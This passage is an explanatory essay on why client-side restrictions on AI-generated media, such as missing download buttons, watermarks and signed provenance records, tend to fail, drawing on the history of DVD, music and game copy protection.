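# Why client-side restrictions on AI-generated media keep failing, and which controls can replace them

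## What are client-side restrictions, and what are they meant to prevent?

A client-side restriction is a limit on using or copying media, enforced by software or hardware on the user's own device. Services that generate images, video, music and speech with AI rely on many such limits. For example, an app may have no command for saving a video, a phone may block screenshots of it, or a moving logo may show viewers where it came from. Film, music and software companies used similar methods long before generative AI, mostly to protect sales.

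Networked software divides its work between servers and clients. A server is a computer that a company runs, usually in a data centre, to answer requests from many people. A client, such as a phone app, a web browser or a television, sends the requests and displays the answers. When someone asks an AI service for a video, the client sends a written request (a prompt) to the server, which runs the AI model and sends back the finished video.

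A client-side restriction applies after the picture and sound have reached the user's device, and it holds only while that device behaves as the AI company intended. A server-side control takes effect on the company's machines, before anything reaches the user. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety document for the company's video generator, describes two server-side controls. Automated classifiers block some prompts before the model starts work, and further checks withhold finished videos that break the rules.

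Security engineers have long treated that dependence as a design flaw. *CWE-602*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, covers servers that rely on the client for protection. A user can alter the client to remove its checks. MITRE recommends repeating every check on the server. This works well for actions the server has to approve anyway, such as a change of address, but not for a video that is already playing on a phone, which needs no further approval. According to MITRE, client checks can still inform honest users of the rules. They can also help reveal tampering, because a request that an unaltered client would have blocked suggests that someone has changed the client.

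### A 20-second clip

The example used throughout is a user of an online AI service who has made a 20-second clip showing a real person and wants to post it on another site without the label that marks it as AI-generated.

The service is imaginary, but its rules resemble those of Sora, OpenAI's video app, which closed in April 2026. Sora users could let other people put their likeness into videos. OpenAI's page on this feature, *Characters*, told users that nobody could download a draft in which they appeared and that published videos would always carry a watermark. (Pro subscribers could download unmarked videos if they were the only person shown.) The clip's length is also realistic. OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, gives 20 seconds as the longest single generation. On that developer service, which closed in September 2026, OpenAI's servers blocked any generation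 of real people, so the clip could not have been made there.

In the example, the draft has no download button. The published version carries a visible logo, a signed statement of its origin and a hidden watermark.

### The forms that restrictions take

Seven forms turn up repeatedly on AI-generated media. Services often combine several of them.

- Missing download buttons. The app or web page plays the clip but has no command for saving it. Nothing else stands in the way, since the data still reaches the device.
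- Blocked copying. Code in the page or app switches off the usual commands for copying or saving an image, and the browser or app carries out that instruction.
- Visible marks. The service stamps a logo or label that people can see or hear into the media. Many Sora videos had a moving mark with the creator's name in it, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).
- Screen-capture blocking. Screen capture means saving what a device displays, as a still screenshot or a recording, using the device itself. On Google's Android system, as Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities* explains, an app can flag a window as secure; the operating system then blocks screenshots of that window and keeps it off non-secure displays such as a television.
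- Expiring or view-once items. The app deletes the item, or stops showing it, after a set time or a single viewing.
- Encrypted playback. The service sends scrambled media that only an approved player can unscramble.
- Filters and marks added on the user's machine. When the AI model runs on the user's own computer, a program on that computer has to refuse forbidden requests or add the watermark.

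Two of these fit the definition loosely. A server normally adds the visible mark, and only keeping or removing it happens on the client side. A server can also enforce expiry. Download links on OpenAI's developer service stopped working within an hour of generation, and no change to the user's device could lift that limit. But the expiry did not affect copies already made, and OpenAI advised developers who wanted to keep a video to copy it to their own storage promptly.

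Filters and marks on the user's own machine are the weakest of the seven. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of labelling methods, point out that most personal computers let their owner replace or modify any program, including the one that adds the label. Phones offer more protection because they can report whether the expected program is running unaltered. The weakness is greatest with open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine their behaviour) are public, so anyone can run and alter them at home.

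### Encryption, metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Encryption scrambles data mathematically so that only someone with the right key, a secret piece of data, can restore it. Digital rights management (DRM) combines encryption with licensed players to limit how people copy and play media they have bought or streamed. The DVD is the standard example. *What Every Citizen Should Know About DRM*, Godwin's primer for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, explains that the disc held a scrambled film and that licensed manufacturers built the keys into their players. If one master key opens everything, a single leak exposes every film. Pay-television companies in Europe gave subscribers personal smart cards, which the broadcaster could switch on and off individually.

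The player has to unscramble the film to show it, however many keys there are. A person can then record anything that a screen shows or a speaker plays, and the new recording lacks the copy protection. Engineers call this the analog hole.

Companies can also use keys to sign data. A company signs with a key that it keeps secret, and other people can then check that the signature is the company's and that nobody has changed the data since. Signing doesn't hide the data. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies the picture or sound in a file, such as the date or the name of the AI tool. A signed record of origin is metadata about how someone made a file, with a cryptographic signature that fails verification if the record changes. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft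 helped to found, and users see it as Content Credentials. A valid signature identifies who vouches for the record. As Young and colleagues stress, it doesn't prove that the content is true. It also doesn't keep the record attached to the file.

NIST, the American government's standards institute, defines a watermark in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) as information embedded in the pixels, sound or words themselves rather than in a separate field. By this definition, the logo on the example clip is a watermark, though "visible mark" is a clearer name. An invisible watermark consists of changes that are too small for people to notice but that a matching detector can find. According to Godwin, people must not perceive the watermark, machines must detect it reliably, and nobody should be able to remove it without spoiling the content. These requirements conflict, and Godwin,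 writing in the DVD era, doubted that any design could meet all three.

A forensic mark is an invisible watermark that differs for each recipient. If a studio sends out ten preview copies of a film and one of them leaks, the mark in the leaked copy identifies whose it was.

A fingerprint is a compact description that a computer calculates from the media itself, without adding anything to it, and then checks against a database. Some fingerprints match only exact copies, while others tolerate minor edits. Online platforms already use such matching to recognise known illegal images. If the service in the example had stored a fingerprint of the clip, it could recognise a copy that had lost both its logo and its signed record. But the database would have to supply any information about who made the clip and what anyone may do with it, because the fingerprint contains none.

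### Four different goals

Client-side restrictions have at least four purposes, though companies and lawmakers tend to discuss them as if they had one. The same event can count as a success for one purpose and a failure for another.

Some services are closed, meaning that people can make and play media there but not export it. The music industry calls this a "walled garden". Keeping media inside the service has commercial motives, but it can also protect the people depicted. OpenAI told Sora users that they could delete any video containing their likeness at any time, including drafts. That promise holds only if the videos stay inside the service, because deleting a video from the company's servers doesn't remove copies that have already left.

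Keeping a label attached is a separate aim that doesn't require limiting where the file goes. Suppose the 20-second clip turns up on another site with its logo and signed record intact. The walled garden has failed to contain the clip, but the labelling has worked, because everyone who sees the clip can learn that it is synthetic.

NIST distinguishes harms that fall on particular people, such as intimate images made without consent, from those spread across society, such as disinformation. A label may make a deception less effective, but it does much less for someone in a fake intimate video, because viewers who know it is fake have still seen it. That harm can occur within the service, without anyone copying the video. Young and colleagues report an internal Microsoft analysis of 14 categories of risk, from fraud to harassment, in which analysts expected signed records, watermarks or fingerprints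 to do little to reduce harm in some of the categories. Stopping a harmful image from spreading is therefore a separate goal, and it may call for preventing the image from being made or for platforms to take it down.

Protecting licensing income is the oldest of the four aims and the one that best tolerates failure. If the clip includes a hit song, the song's owner wants payment, but a few unpaid copies matter little as long as enough people keep paying. Godwin notes that DVD sales kept growing strongly after the disc's encryption had failed. This shows that a market can stay healthy after copy protection fails, but not that the encryption caused the sales.

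How well a restriction needs to work depends on what it protects. Expo's *ScreenCapture*, the documentation for a tool that helps app makers block screenshots, says the tool is commonly used when a screen displays sensitive information or paid content. Stopping nine in ten would-be copiers might satisfy the seller of a film, but a single copy of an intimate clip could be enough to cause serious harm to the person in it.

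### Three kinds of user

Whether a client-side restriction works also depends on who is trying to get the copy. Most work on a casual user who wants to show a clip to a friend, finds no download button, and sends a link instead. They work partly because they make the rule known and partly because getting around them is a nuisance.

A determined individual wants a particular clip and will spend an evening on it, and their success depends partly on skill. Young and colleagues judge that novices can easily remove visible marks, that removing the best invisible watermarks takes a sophisticated actor, and that the most advanced attackers, such as governments, can defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints.

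That ranking covers what people can do for themselves, so it misses the person who builds a tool for others. The toolmaker, who may have no interest in the clip, solves the problem once and publishes the result, and people with far less skill can then repeat it. Godwin quotes cryptographers' phrase for systems with this vulnerability, "Break Once Break Everywhere". The DVD's designers had tried to avoid it by making it possible to shut out players whose keys had leaked. Then Jon Johansen, a Norwegian, published a program that worked around the scrambling in general, and the films it unscrambled could be played on any device and copied online. Godwin says using the program still took some sophistication, so a published tool lowers the skill required but doesn't always eliminate it. Anti-circumvention law forbids breaking a technical lock or supplying tools to do so, separately from any copyright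 infringement, so it applies to both toolmakers and users.

The user with the 20-second clip could start out as either of the first two. Removing the label takes more intent than sharing a joke, but it needn't take more skill if a toolmaker has already made it easy.

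## Why can a device not hide media from the person allowed to play it?

Encryption works well when two people want to keep a secret from a third. A bank scrambles an account statement, the customer's phone unscrambles it, and anyone listening in on the Wi-Fi gets gibberish. The message stays safe even if the eavesdropper has all of the scrambled text and knows exactly how the scrambling works, because the eavesdropper doesn't have the key (Doctorow, 2004, *Microsoft Research DRM talk*). Keys are short, so the sender and receiver can guard them.

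When a studio sells an encrypted film, the buyer is both the intended recipient and the person the encryption is meant to guard against. The buyer has to be able to watch the film, so the studio must supply the encrypted film, a player that can decrypt it and a working key. Doctorow, a novelist who then worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, concluded that the key is then no longer secret. The studio can only hide it inside something the buyer owns. A longer key wouldn't help, because the buyer can look for the key there instead of guessing it.

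*Copyright and DRM* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes the usual arrangement. The seller encrypts the film with one key and sends each customer a licence. The licence contains that key, encrypted so that only the customer's player can read it, and a list of rules, such as how many times the film may play. The player recovers the key from the licence, decrypts the film, and sends the pictures to the screen and the sound to the speakers. During playback the device therefore holds the key, then the decrypted data, then the finished pictures, and someone copying the film needs only one of these.

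Designers can move the unscrambling from an ordinary program to a special chip, or into the monitor and speakers. Each move shortens the path that unprotected media travels inside the device, but the device must still turn the media into light and sound that a person or a camera can pick up.

In the running example, encryption can hide the 20-second clip from strangers on the network, but not from the user who asked for it. The draft is even less protected, because its only restriction is a missing download button.

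The argument is about copying and doesn't apply to every kind of label. A logo or an invisible watermark is part of the picture, so a plain copy includes it. A device that can't prevent copies may still produce labelled ones, though editing may remove the label.

### Tamper-resistant hardware

A secret stored in a device can still be hard to extract. Anderson recalls the computer industry telling music companies that DRM was intrinsically impossible on an ordinary PC, which runs any program its owner chooses. Games consoles and iPhones are more resistant because they run only programs that carry an approved signature. In *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2000) argued that nobody can rely on a program running on someone else's computer. But he thought secure hardware might slow professional pirates by a few years, whereas a software player would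 last only weeks.

Pay television provides good evidence about hardware protection. European broadcasters gave subscribers smart cards that sent the decoder a new key about every half-second. According to Anderson, counterfeiters in the mid-1990s could copy a new card within months, and by mid-1995 Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. Card makers later built secret encryption methods into the chip's circuits, so only a handful of laboratories could copy a card. The industry hired many of those laboratories as consultants and put the main commercial pirates out of business through prosecutions and lawsuits.

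But the cards were there to keep out people who hadn't paid, and did nothing to hide a programme from a subscriber entitled to watch it. Pirate cards also had to keep working, so the broadcaster had a new chance to disable them every month, whereas someone who has copied a film needs nothing more from the studio.

### The darknet argument

If even good hardware leaves a few people able to make a clean copy, the damage depends on where that copy goes next. Four Microsoft engineers took up this question in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital works, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. (The word now more often refers to hidden parts of the internet.) The paper rests on three assumptions:

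1. Some fraction of users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

The first assumption can hold even if nobody breaks the protection, since a work may leak before the seller protects it. Pay-television subscribers could also record what they had paid to watch, using equipment that cost about $100 at the time.

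Once one expert has extracted a film and leaked it without the lock, other people can download it without any special skill. In *Measuring the Digital Millennium Copyright Act Against the Darknet*, von Lohmann (2004), a lawyer at EFF, concluded that a single leak is therefore enough to defeat the lock. He was answering a common defence of DRM, that it is a "speed bump" meant for ordinary customers and not for experts.

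Biddle and colleagues observed that a tool for breaking copy protection can spread over the darknet just as a copied film does. Schneier (2001), in *CRYPTO-GRAM, May 15, 2001*, compared copy protection with a safe that keeps out 99.9% of burglars. Such a safe is good because the other 0.1% will rarely try to open it. Copy protection that stops 99.9% of people fails as soon as one of the rest publishes a tool that others can use.

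The paper's conclusions were more qualified than its reputation suggests. A darknet needs a supply of new works, a network to carry them, devices to play them on, a way to search, and somewhere to store copies. DRM interferes only with the supply. Legal action had already damaged search by shutting down central music servers and Napster, an early file-sharing service that kept a central index. Biddle and colleagues thought that even a weak lock would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups, but that even a sophisticated lock would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly. They thought the interesting cases lay between these extremes, and called for measurements of how fast copies spread.

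"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" is especially critical of proposals to make every player look for watermarks and refuse unlicensed copies. It argues that owners could replace a detector that was only software, that the detectors' secret keys would leak, and that few people would choose a device that played less than its competitors. It leaves open whether forensic marks, which identify the buyer, would deter sharing. It advises sellers to compete on convenience and price with the darknet, meaning the networks people use to share copies. Customers value a locked song less than a free unlocked one, so adding security could cost the seller money.

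None of this was new to specialists. Wallach wrote in *Copy Protection Technology Is Doomed* (2001) that systems built to stop copying had always failed and would keep failing. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in *DarkNet* (Freedom to Tinker, 2002) that independent security experts had agreed on the paper's claims for some years. He attributed the attention it drew to the persuasive power of the word "darknet" and to its authors' employer, Microsoft, which had supported DRM, though the paper stated that its opinions were not necessarily the company's. The experts' agreement rested on experience with locks that had failed, and nobody had yet measured how much copying those locks had prevented before they failed.

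### How many copies leak

The effect of a large audience is easy to calculate. Suppose a million people receive a film and one recipient in 100,000 can and will make a clean copy. These numbers are invented for illustration, as are the others in this calculation. On average, ten people will make a copy. If each recipient acts independently, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−10 ≈ 0.000045,

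or about 0.005%. To have an even chance of no leak at all, the studio would need a lock that only one recipient in 1.4 million would get past. For a 95% chance, the figure would have to be about one in 20 million.

Recipients aren't independent, because they all face the same lock. No copies leak in a year when nobody can open it, however large the audience, but once somebody publishes an easy tool for opening it, far more than ten people will make copies. Real results are therefore likely to be more extreme than the formula's estimate, with long periods without leaks followed by complete failure.

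Audience size matters just as much. If a studio sends a preview to ten people, each with the same one-in-100,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of any leak is only about one in 10,000. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to works that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and excluded military, industrial and personal secrets.

### Keeping the black market small

Defenders of DRM replied that it doesn't have to be perfect. Solveig Singleton of the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a market-oriented think tank, argued in 2006 that sellers must exclude some free riders, but not all. According to EFF, which published von Lohmann's reply, Singleton's test was whether enough paying customers remained. A colleague of Singleton's objected that the darknet argument "proves too much", since it shows only that a black market will exist, and law and social norms are meant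 to shrink that market.

The technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front contrasted file sharing with drug smuggling. If border guards stop 90% of the cocaine entering a country, consumption falls by about 90%, other things being equal, but every copy of a file can produce more copies. In the blog's example, 1,000 buyers upload an album and the number of copies doubles every six hours, so a million people have it in about three days. If DRM and a ban on circumvention tools cut the number of uploaders to five, it still reaches a million people in about five days.

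Removing 99.5% of the original leaks delays the spread by about two days, because five copies grow to 1,000 in fewer than eight doublings, or roughly 46 hours at this rate. Even one leaked copy would reach a million people in about five days.

The calculation assumes that copies keep spreading freely, which is part of what the two sides disagreed about. A seller might do better by making copies hard to find than by preventing the first leak. Felten considered this possibility in Freedom to Tinker's *DMCA, and Disrupting the Darknet*, and accepted that lawsuits and technical attacks on file-sharing networks were having some effect. But the locks contributed nothing to that effect, because the files on those networks no longer had locks. Singleton, replying to critics on the Technology Liberation Front blog in May 2006, called von Lohmann's response the best because it returned to whether locks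 were needed at all. She thought better ways of identifying people online might make enforcement easier, but expected people to try to defeat those too.

Two days can also be valuable if most sales come soon after release. The blog's example leaves out the money from those early sales and counts the people who wait as lost customers either way.

Small obstacles probably change what ordinary people do. In 1981 Anderson worked for a company whose stock-control software displayed a fault message every few months, with a request to telephone. Staff checked the licence and gave paying customers a password to keep the system running. Anyone who understood the mechanism could have defeated it easily, but it worked because the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk who made the call.

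Obstacles can also push honest customers toward unlocked copies. Doctorow told of a mother of three who bought a children's film on DVD and tried to copy it to tape, so that the children could ruin the tape instead of the disc. Copy protection spoiled the recording. She knew how to connect two machines but not how to get around the protection, and Doctorow expected her to download the film next time. The clerk in 1981 had no such alternative, and this kind of obstacle works best when people can't easily find an unlocked copy.

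### One clip, one recipient

For most AI-generated clips, no unlocked copy exists elsewhere. A film studio protects one work against many recipients, while an AI service protects many works, each against the one person who asked for it. If one user saves a clip, other users' clips stay protected. Von Lohmann noted in 2004 that the darknet argument would not apply in the same way to something like one person's medical records, which few people receive and few people want. The same is largely true of a private clip until its maker shares it.

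Suppose, again as an illustration, that a million users each make one clip and that 95% of them give up when they find no download button. The missing button then keeps 950,000 different clips on the service, although the other 50,000 can still leave. A film lock with the same success rate would be almost useless, because the 50,000 copies would all be of the same film and any one of them could supply the whole world.

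If somebody then publishes an easy tool and the share of users who give up falls to 80%, users can extract 200,000 clips, four times as many as before. Tools matter more here than they do for films, because every user of the AI service has to extract their own clip, while someone who downloads a pirated film doesn't have to break the copy protection. Anything that makes tools scarcer or less reliable, such as a redesigned app or a law against supplying them, should therefore have a larger effect than it would for films.

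The averages are a poor measure of harm, however, because the users who give up are the ones who cared least. Suppose that 1,000 of the million users made their clips to deceive people or humiliate someone, and that all 1,000 persist. The missing button still stops 950,000 copies, most of them harmless, but none of the 1,000 made to deceive or humiliate. The user in the running example wants to post a clip of a real person without its label, so a missing button is unlikely to stop them.

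The advantage of having a single recipient also ends when that recipient posts the clip publicly. If the clip attracts interest and spreads widely, the darknet argument applies in full. If its audience doubled every six hours, it could reach a million people within a week, and nothing on the original user's device could slow it.

Unlike a film studio, an AI service receives a request on its servers before it makes each work, so it can refuse to make the work.

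### Recording an output and copying a program

Playing a film once shows all of it, so someone who records the full playback has a complete copy, apart from some loss of quality. The same is true of a song, a photograph or a generated clip.

A recording of a video game shows the result of one player's choices, and the viewer can't change them. A game with just 20 two-way choices has 1,048,576 possible routes. The recording contains one, and a person needs the program to play the others.

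A program that runs on the user's own machine has some of the same problems as a film. Biddle and colleagues considered software easier to protect than passive media because it only has to resist alteration, while protected media also depends on secrets that the player must hide. But they noted that every software copy-protection system deployed by 2002 had failed. Anderson describes hobbyists who removed the checks for sport and competed to publish unprotected versions first. Software makers could stop them by keeping an essential part of the program where customers couldn't copy it, in a separate hardware device, on a licence server or, more recently, in the cloud. Much of the industry has since moved to subscriptions for programs that run partly or wholly online, and Anderson says copy protection is no longer a problem for these.

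An AI model that runs only on a company's servers has this kind of protection, unlike an open-weight model. The user's device receives a finished clip but not the parameters that produced it. Someone who copies the clip still can't make a different one without sending another request, which the company can charge for or refuse. Thieves can break into the servers, and a rival can train an imitation on a large collection of outputs, but both take far more effort than keeping a video that is already on a phone.

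Schneier described players of multiplayer online games who used programs that reacted faster than any human could. Game companies tried to block these programs, but the players controlled the computers the programs ran on. Some companies eventually held their tournament finals at trade shows, on computers the companies controlled. A company that sells videos to people at home can't do the same. It can withhold its model by running it on its own servers, but it has to send customers every clip it wants them to see.

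## What did copy protection achieve for music, film and games?

Most copy protection on films, music and games was broken, some of it within weeks. But protection that lasted through the main sales period may have paid for itself, and protection may drive customers away even if it is never broken, so sales figures matter as much as the dates of the failures.

### The DVD

Film studios introduced the DVD in the United States in 1996. The format's Content Scrambling System (CSS) depended on manufacturers keeping their keys secret, and it worked until October 1999, when Johansen's program appeared online.

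By early 2000 the studios had released more than 4,000 films on DVD, and shops had sold more than five million players. Nearly all the players depended on the same copy-protection scheme, so the studios couldn't replace it without making those players useless. A single program that broke the scheme therefore unlocked every film already on DVD and every new one, and the studios were releasing more than 40 a month. The federal district court in Manhattan (2000) barred the defendants in the studios' lawsuit from posting the program, but copies had already spread.

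Johansen's program damaged the studios' control over copying much more than their control over manufacturers. A company that wanted to sell a legal DVD player still needed a CSS licence, and the licence required it to follow rules such as region codes, which stop a disc from one part of the world playing in another.

### The Secure Digital Music Initiative

Music was harder to protect because ordinary CDs hold unencrypted sound. In the late 1990s, record companies and technology firms formed the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) to make future players enforce copying rules. According to Salon's *Whatever happened to SDMI?* (2002), SDMI's director, Leonardo Chiariglione, warned that if the initiative failed, the internet would become "a world where nothing happens".

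The plan depended on invisible watermarks. A new player would check for the mark and refuse to play a marked song if someone had compressed the file, as people usually did before sharing music online. The mark would have to withstand people who owned both the songs and the players and tried to remove it.

SDMI tested four watermarks in a public contest that ran for about three weeks from 15 September 2000. For each watermark, it supplied one song with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark only. Entrants had to make the mark in the second song undetectable without changing how the song sounded, and an automatic checker judged their attempts. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, reports that a team led by Felten got past the checker for all four watermarks.

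SDMI gave entrants less information than a pirate with a real player would have. But people disputed whether all of the team's versions sounded good enough to satisfy expert listeners. Craver and colleagues were confident that with more marked music they could have made the distortion no worse than what the watermarks themselves added. The team reached no firm result on the contest's two technologies that didn't use watermarks, because one checker malfunctioned and SDMI supplied no music for the other.

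The team gave up its claim to a small cash payment that required confidentiality, and wrote a paper. Oppenheim wrote to Felten about the planned publication on behalf of the American record companies' trade association (*RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, 2001). In *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case*, EFF, which represented the researchers, described the letter as a threat to sue. The paper was withdrawn from a workshop that April, the day before the researchers were due to present it. USENIX, an association of computing professionals, published it in August.

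SDMI never chose a watermark. In May 2001 it suspended its deliberations because members couldn't agree on any combination of the proposed technologies, the trade magazine TWICE reported. A spokesman attributed the deadlock to members' differing needs, and one member said support had fallen because music companies were already adopting rival DRM systems for their own download services. The contest was therefore at most one of several causes. The group planned to discuss its future in September but postponed the meeting indefinitely, according to TWICE's *SDMI Indefinitely Postpones A Reevaluation Of Its Future*.

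### Software on Sony BMG's CDs

By 2005 Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, was selling CDs with copy-protection software. The discs had to play in ordinary CD players, so the company couldn't encrypt the music. Instead it used two products, XCP and MediaMax, which installed software on Windows computers to interfere with other programs that tried to read the disc. The protection could work only if buyers let the software onto their computers and left it there.

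Halderman and Felten, in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, argued that no CD copy-protection system could keep songs off file-sharing networks, and that industry leaders knew this. Slowing copying between friends was a more realistic aim. If Alice can't copy a CD for Bob, Bob may buy his own. The label might also charge extra for moving songs to a portable player, or show advertisements in the music program that came on the disc.

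The two firms that wrote the software were start-ups with little reputation, so they had much less to lose than Sony BMG if something went wrong. Reaching more computers also made their software more attractive to other record labels. Halderman and Felten thought these incentives made the firms more willing than Sony BMG to accept security risks.

On 31 October 2005 the software expert Mark Russinovich reported that XCP concealed itself with a rootkit, software that intruders use to hide their presence. Researchers then found that the rootkit made computers easier to attack and that MediaMax installed software even when the owner refused the licence agreement. They also found that both products secretly sent usage information to the companies. The first removal tools on the companies' websites created further security holes.

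Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs. Halderman and Felten, citing a customers' lawsuit, put the totals at more than 4.7 million CDs with XCP and over 20 million with MediaMax. The Arizona Attorney General put the number distributed during 2005 at more than 12 million (*Terry Goddard Announces Claims Process in SONY BMG Settlement*). The US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement in January 2007 (*CDs' Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks*). Without admitting a violation, Sony BMG agreed to exchange affected discs for unprotected ones and to pay customers up to $150 for damage caused by trying to remove the software.

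Sony BMG's two copy-protection systems gave its music very little protection. Halderman and Felten judged them no harder to defeat than earlier, simpler systems. They harmed people who had paid for the music, but not those who downloaded unprotected copies.

### Revoking keys and renewing software

A CD can last for decades, and Sony BMG couldn't change the software on a disc it had already sold. Halderman and Felten considered whether online updates could help. Buyers gain nothing from an update that only tightens the limits on copying, and they have many ways to block it. The software could refuse to play any protected disc until the owner accepted the update, but then honest owners would lose their music if their computers were offline or the vendor went bankrupt.

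The designers of Blu-ray, which went on sale in 2006, planned for leaks from the start. Its encryption system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), allows revocation, which means a studio can make new discs that a compromised player can't decrypt but other players can. This works because each player holds several keys, each shared with a different group of players.

A simple version has eight players. Each player has its own key, a key it shares with one other player, a key it shares within a group of four, and a key that all eight share. Normally the studio encrypts the film's key once, using the key that all eight share. If player 1's keys leak, the studio instead encrypts the film's key three times: once for players 5 to 8, once for players 3 and 4, and once for player 2. Player 1's keys can't decrypt any of these copies. Doubling the number of players adds only one more encrypted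 copy, so shutting out one player among about a billion takes 30 copies. AACS uses a more efficient version of the same idea.

The protection was seriously tested in early 2007, when people published keys taken from software players, including one that opened every disc then on sale. In April the licensing body revoked the affected players, and their owners had to install an update to watch new releases. Lawyers also demanded that websites remove the published key, but users of the news site Digg reposted it until the site stopped deleting it. By the end of May someone had published a key for the new discs too.

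When the leak comes from a popular player, revocation also stops everyone who owns that player from watching new films until they update. The licensing body first has to work out which player leaked.

Software renewal goes further by changing the method of protection as well as the keys. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2003) proposed putting a program on each disc, which the player would run to decode the film. When one scheme failed, studios could put a different one on later releases and reject the stolen keys, as a blogger explained in *Cryptography Research Content Protection* (2003). Evaluators at ISE (2005) found flaws in the then-current AACS specification and concluded that such programs would in many cases protect films significantly better than AACS alone. Blu-ray adopted a version of the idea called BD+. Copying programs could handle BD+ discs by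 2008, and studios and copiers then took turns updating their software.

Neither technique can recall copies that have already been unlocked or alter discs that people already own. If the DVD studios had been able to switch to a perfect new lock in early 2000, with 4,000 films already exposed and 40 new ones a month, they would have needed more than eight years to release as many protected films as unprotected ones. But new releases earn the most, so protecting those 40 a month could still have been worthwhile.

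### The HDCP master key

Intel's High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video sent from a player to a television. The licensing body calculates every device's keys from one master key. If a device's keys leak, the body can add that device to a list, and players will refuse to send it protected video.

In September 2010 an unknown person published the HDCP master key, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone with the necessary skill could then calculate working keys for devices that didn't exist, faster than the licensing body could ban them. Later versions of HDCP use a different system of keys, but that didn't fix the equipment already in people's homes. The leak probably changed less for film pirates than it seemed to, because they could already copy Blu-ray discs.

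### Streaming and secure hardware

Streaming services can recover from a leak faster than disc sellers because the player must get a key from a server before it plays a film. The service can refuse keys to a compromised device as soon as it identifies one, and it has no previously sold discs to protect. The main DRM systems come from Google, Microsoft and Apple.

Many phones and televisions also decrypt films in secure hardware, a protected part of the chip that ordinary programs can't read. Services commonly send their highest-resolution video only to these devices. In January 2019 a researcher announced that he had defeated the software-only version of Widevine, Google's copy protection system. Services generally sent that version lower-resolution video, so the break exposed less than it would have if every device had received the highest resolution.

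Unprotected copies of popular series still tend to reach pirate sites soon after release, and revoking the device they came from doesn't remove them. Copy protection is more useful for protecting subscriptions. Without it, a subscriber could save a hundred films in the first month and then cancel. Many people who would never visit a pirate site might do this if the app had a save button.

### What happened when music lost its locks

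The first download services from the major record companies, MusicNet and Pressplay, opened in December 2001 with strict limits. Customers who stopped subscribing lost the music they had downloaded. In *Peer-to-Peer Networking and Digital Rights Management*, Einhorn and Rosenblatt (2005) reported that subscriptions lagged while illegal sharing continued.

Apple's iTunes Music Store opened in April 2003 with much lighter restrictions. Songs cost 99 cents, and buyers could keep them, put them on iPods, burn unlimited CDs and copy them to three other computers. Apple sold more than 125 million downloads in 18 months. Over the first 12 months, the share of American music downloaders who had ever paid for a song rose from 8% to 22%. The lighter restrictions can't explain all of this growth, because Apple also offered simple prices and a popular player, and during the same period record companies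 began suing people who shared files.

In April 2007, EMI, one of the four major record companies, announced that it would sell its whole catalogue without DRM. The other three still required DRM on iTunes, which had more than 80% of online music sales, but had dropped it completely by April 2009. For two years, some albums had DRM and others didn't. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) used this difference to estimate how DRM affected sales.

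Zhang collected monthly American sales for 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before 2007, and compared the change in EMI's online sales with the change at the other companies:

effect of dropping DRM = (EMI after − EMI before) − (others after − others before).

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all the companies equally, such as the general growth of downloading. EMI's albums sold about 22% better than the others before the change and about 32% better afterwards, an increase of roughly 10%. Zhang's estimates ranged from 8% to 13%, depending on which albums and controls she included. EMI's advantage had shown no clear upward trend beforehand.

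Sales of less popular albums rose the most after EMI unlocked its music. Zhang estimated their increase at 30% in the 2014 draft of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* and 40% in the published version. She favoured the explanation that people discover obscure music when friends share it. To check this, she looked at artists who had recorded for both EMI and another company. Sales of their lesser-known albums from the other company also rose, although EMI's decision hadn't changed those albums. The convenience of unlocked files alone can't easily explain that rise. The result also helps separate the effect of unlocking from the effects of the better sound and initially higher price of EMI's unlocked songs on iTunes.

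The evidence on hits is much weaker. Zhang found no significant effect on albums that had sold more than a million copies, but her margin of error runs from a loss of about 32% to a gain of about 23%. These albums made up 69% of all sales in her sample, while albums that had sold fewer than 50,000 copies made up 2%. Her 10% average gives an obscure album the same weight as a hit, so it doesn't by itself show that total income rose by 10%. However, EMI's former head of digital operations told her that the company's digital sales had risen by about that much.

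Dropping DRM might even reduce piracy, according to a mathematical model of the market in *Removal of restrictions can decrease music piracy* (Vernik, Purohit and Desai, 2011). Restrictions make piracy harder, but they also make the legal product worse for people who never meant to copy it, and some of those people may turn to pirated music. Unlike Zhang's figures, which record what buyers did, the model shows only that this effect is possible.

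### Games in their first weeks

The best evidence that copy protection can earn money comes from computer games. Since 2014 many publishers have used Denuvo, which ties each copy of a game to the buyer's computer and is built into the game's code. People who want to remove it have to work on each game separately. Some games were cracked within days of release, while others lasted for months. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, used that variation to estimate how much money publishers lose when a game is cracked early.

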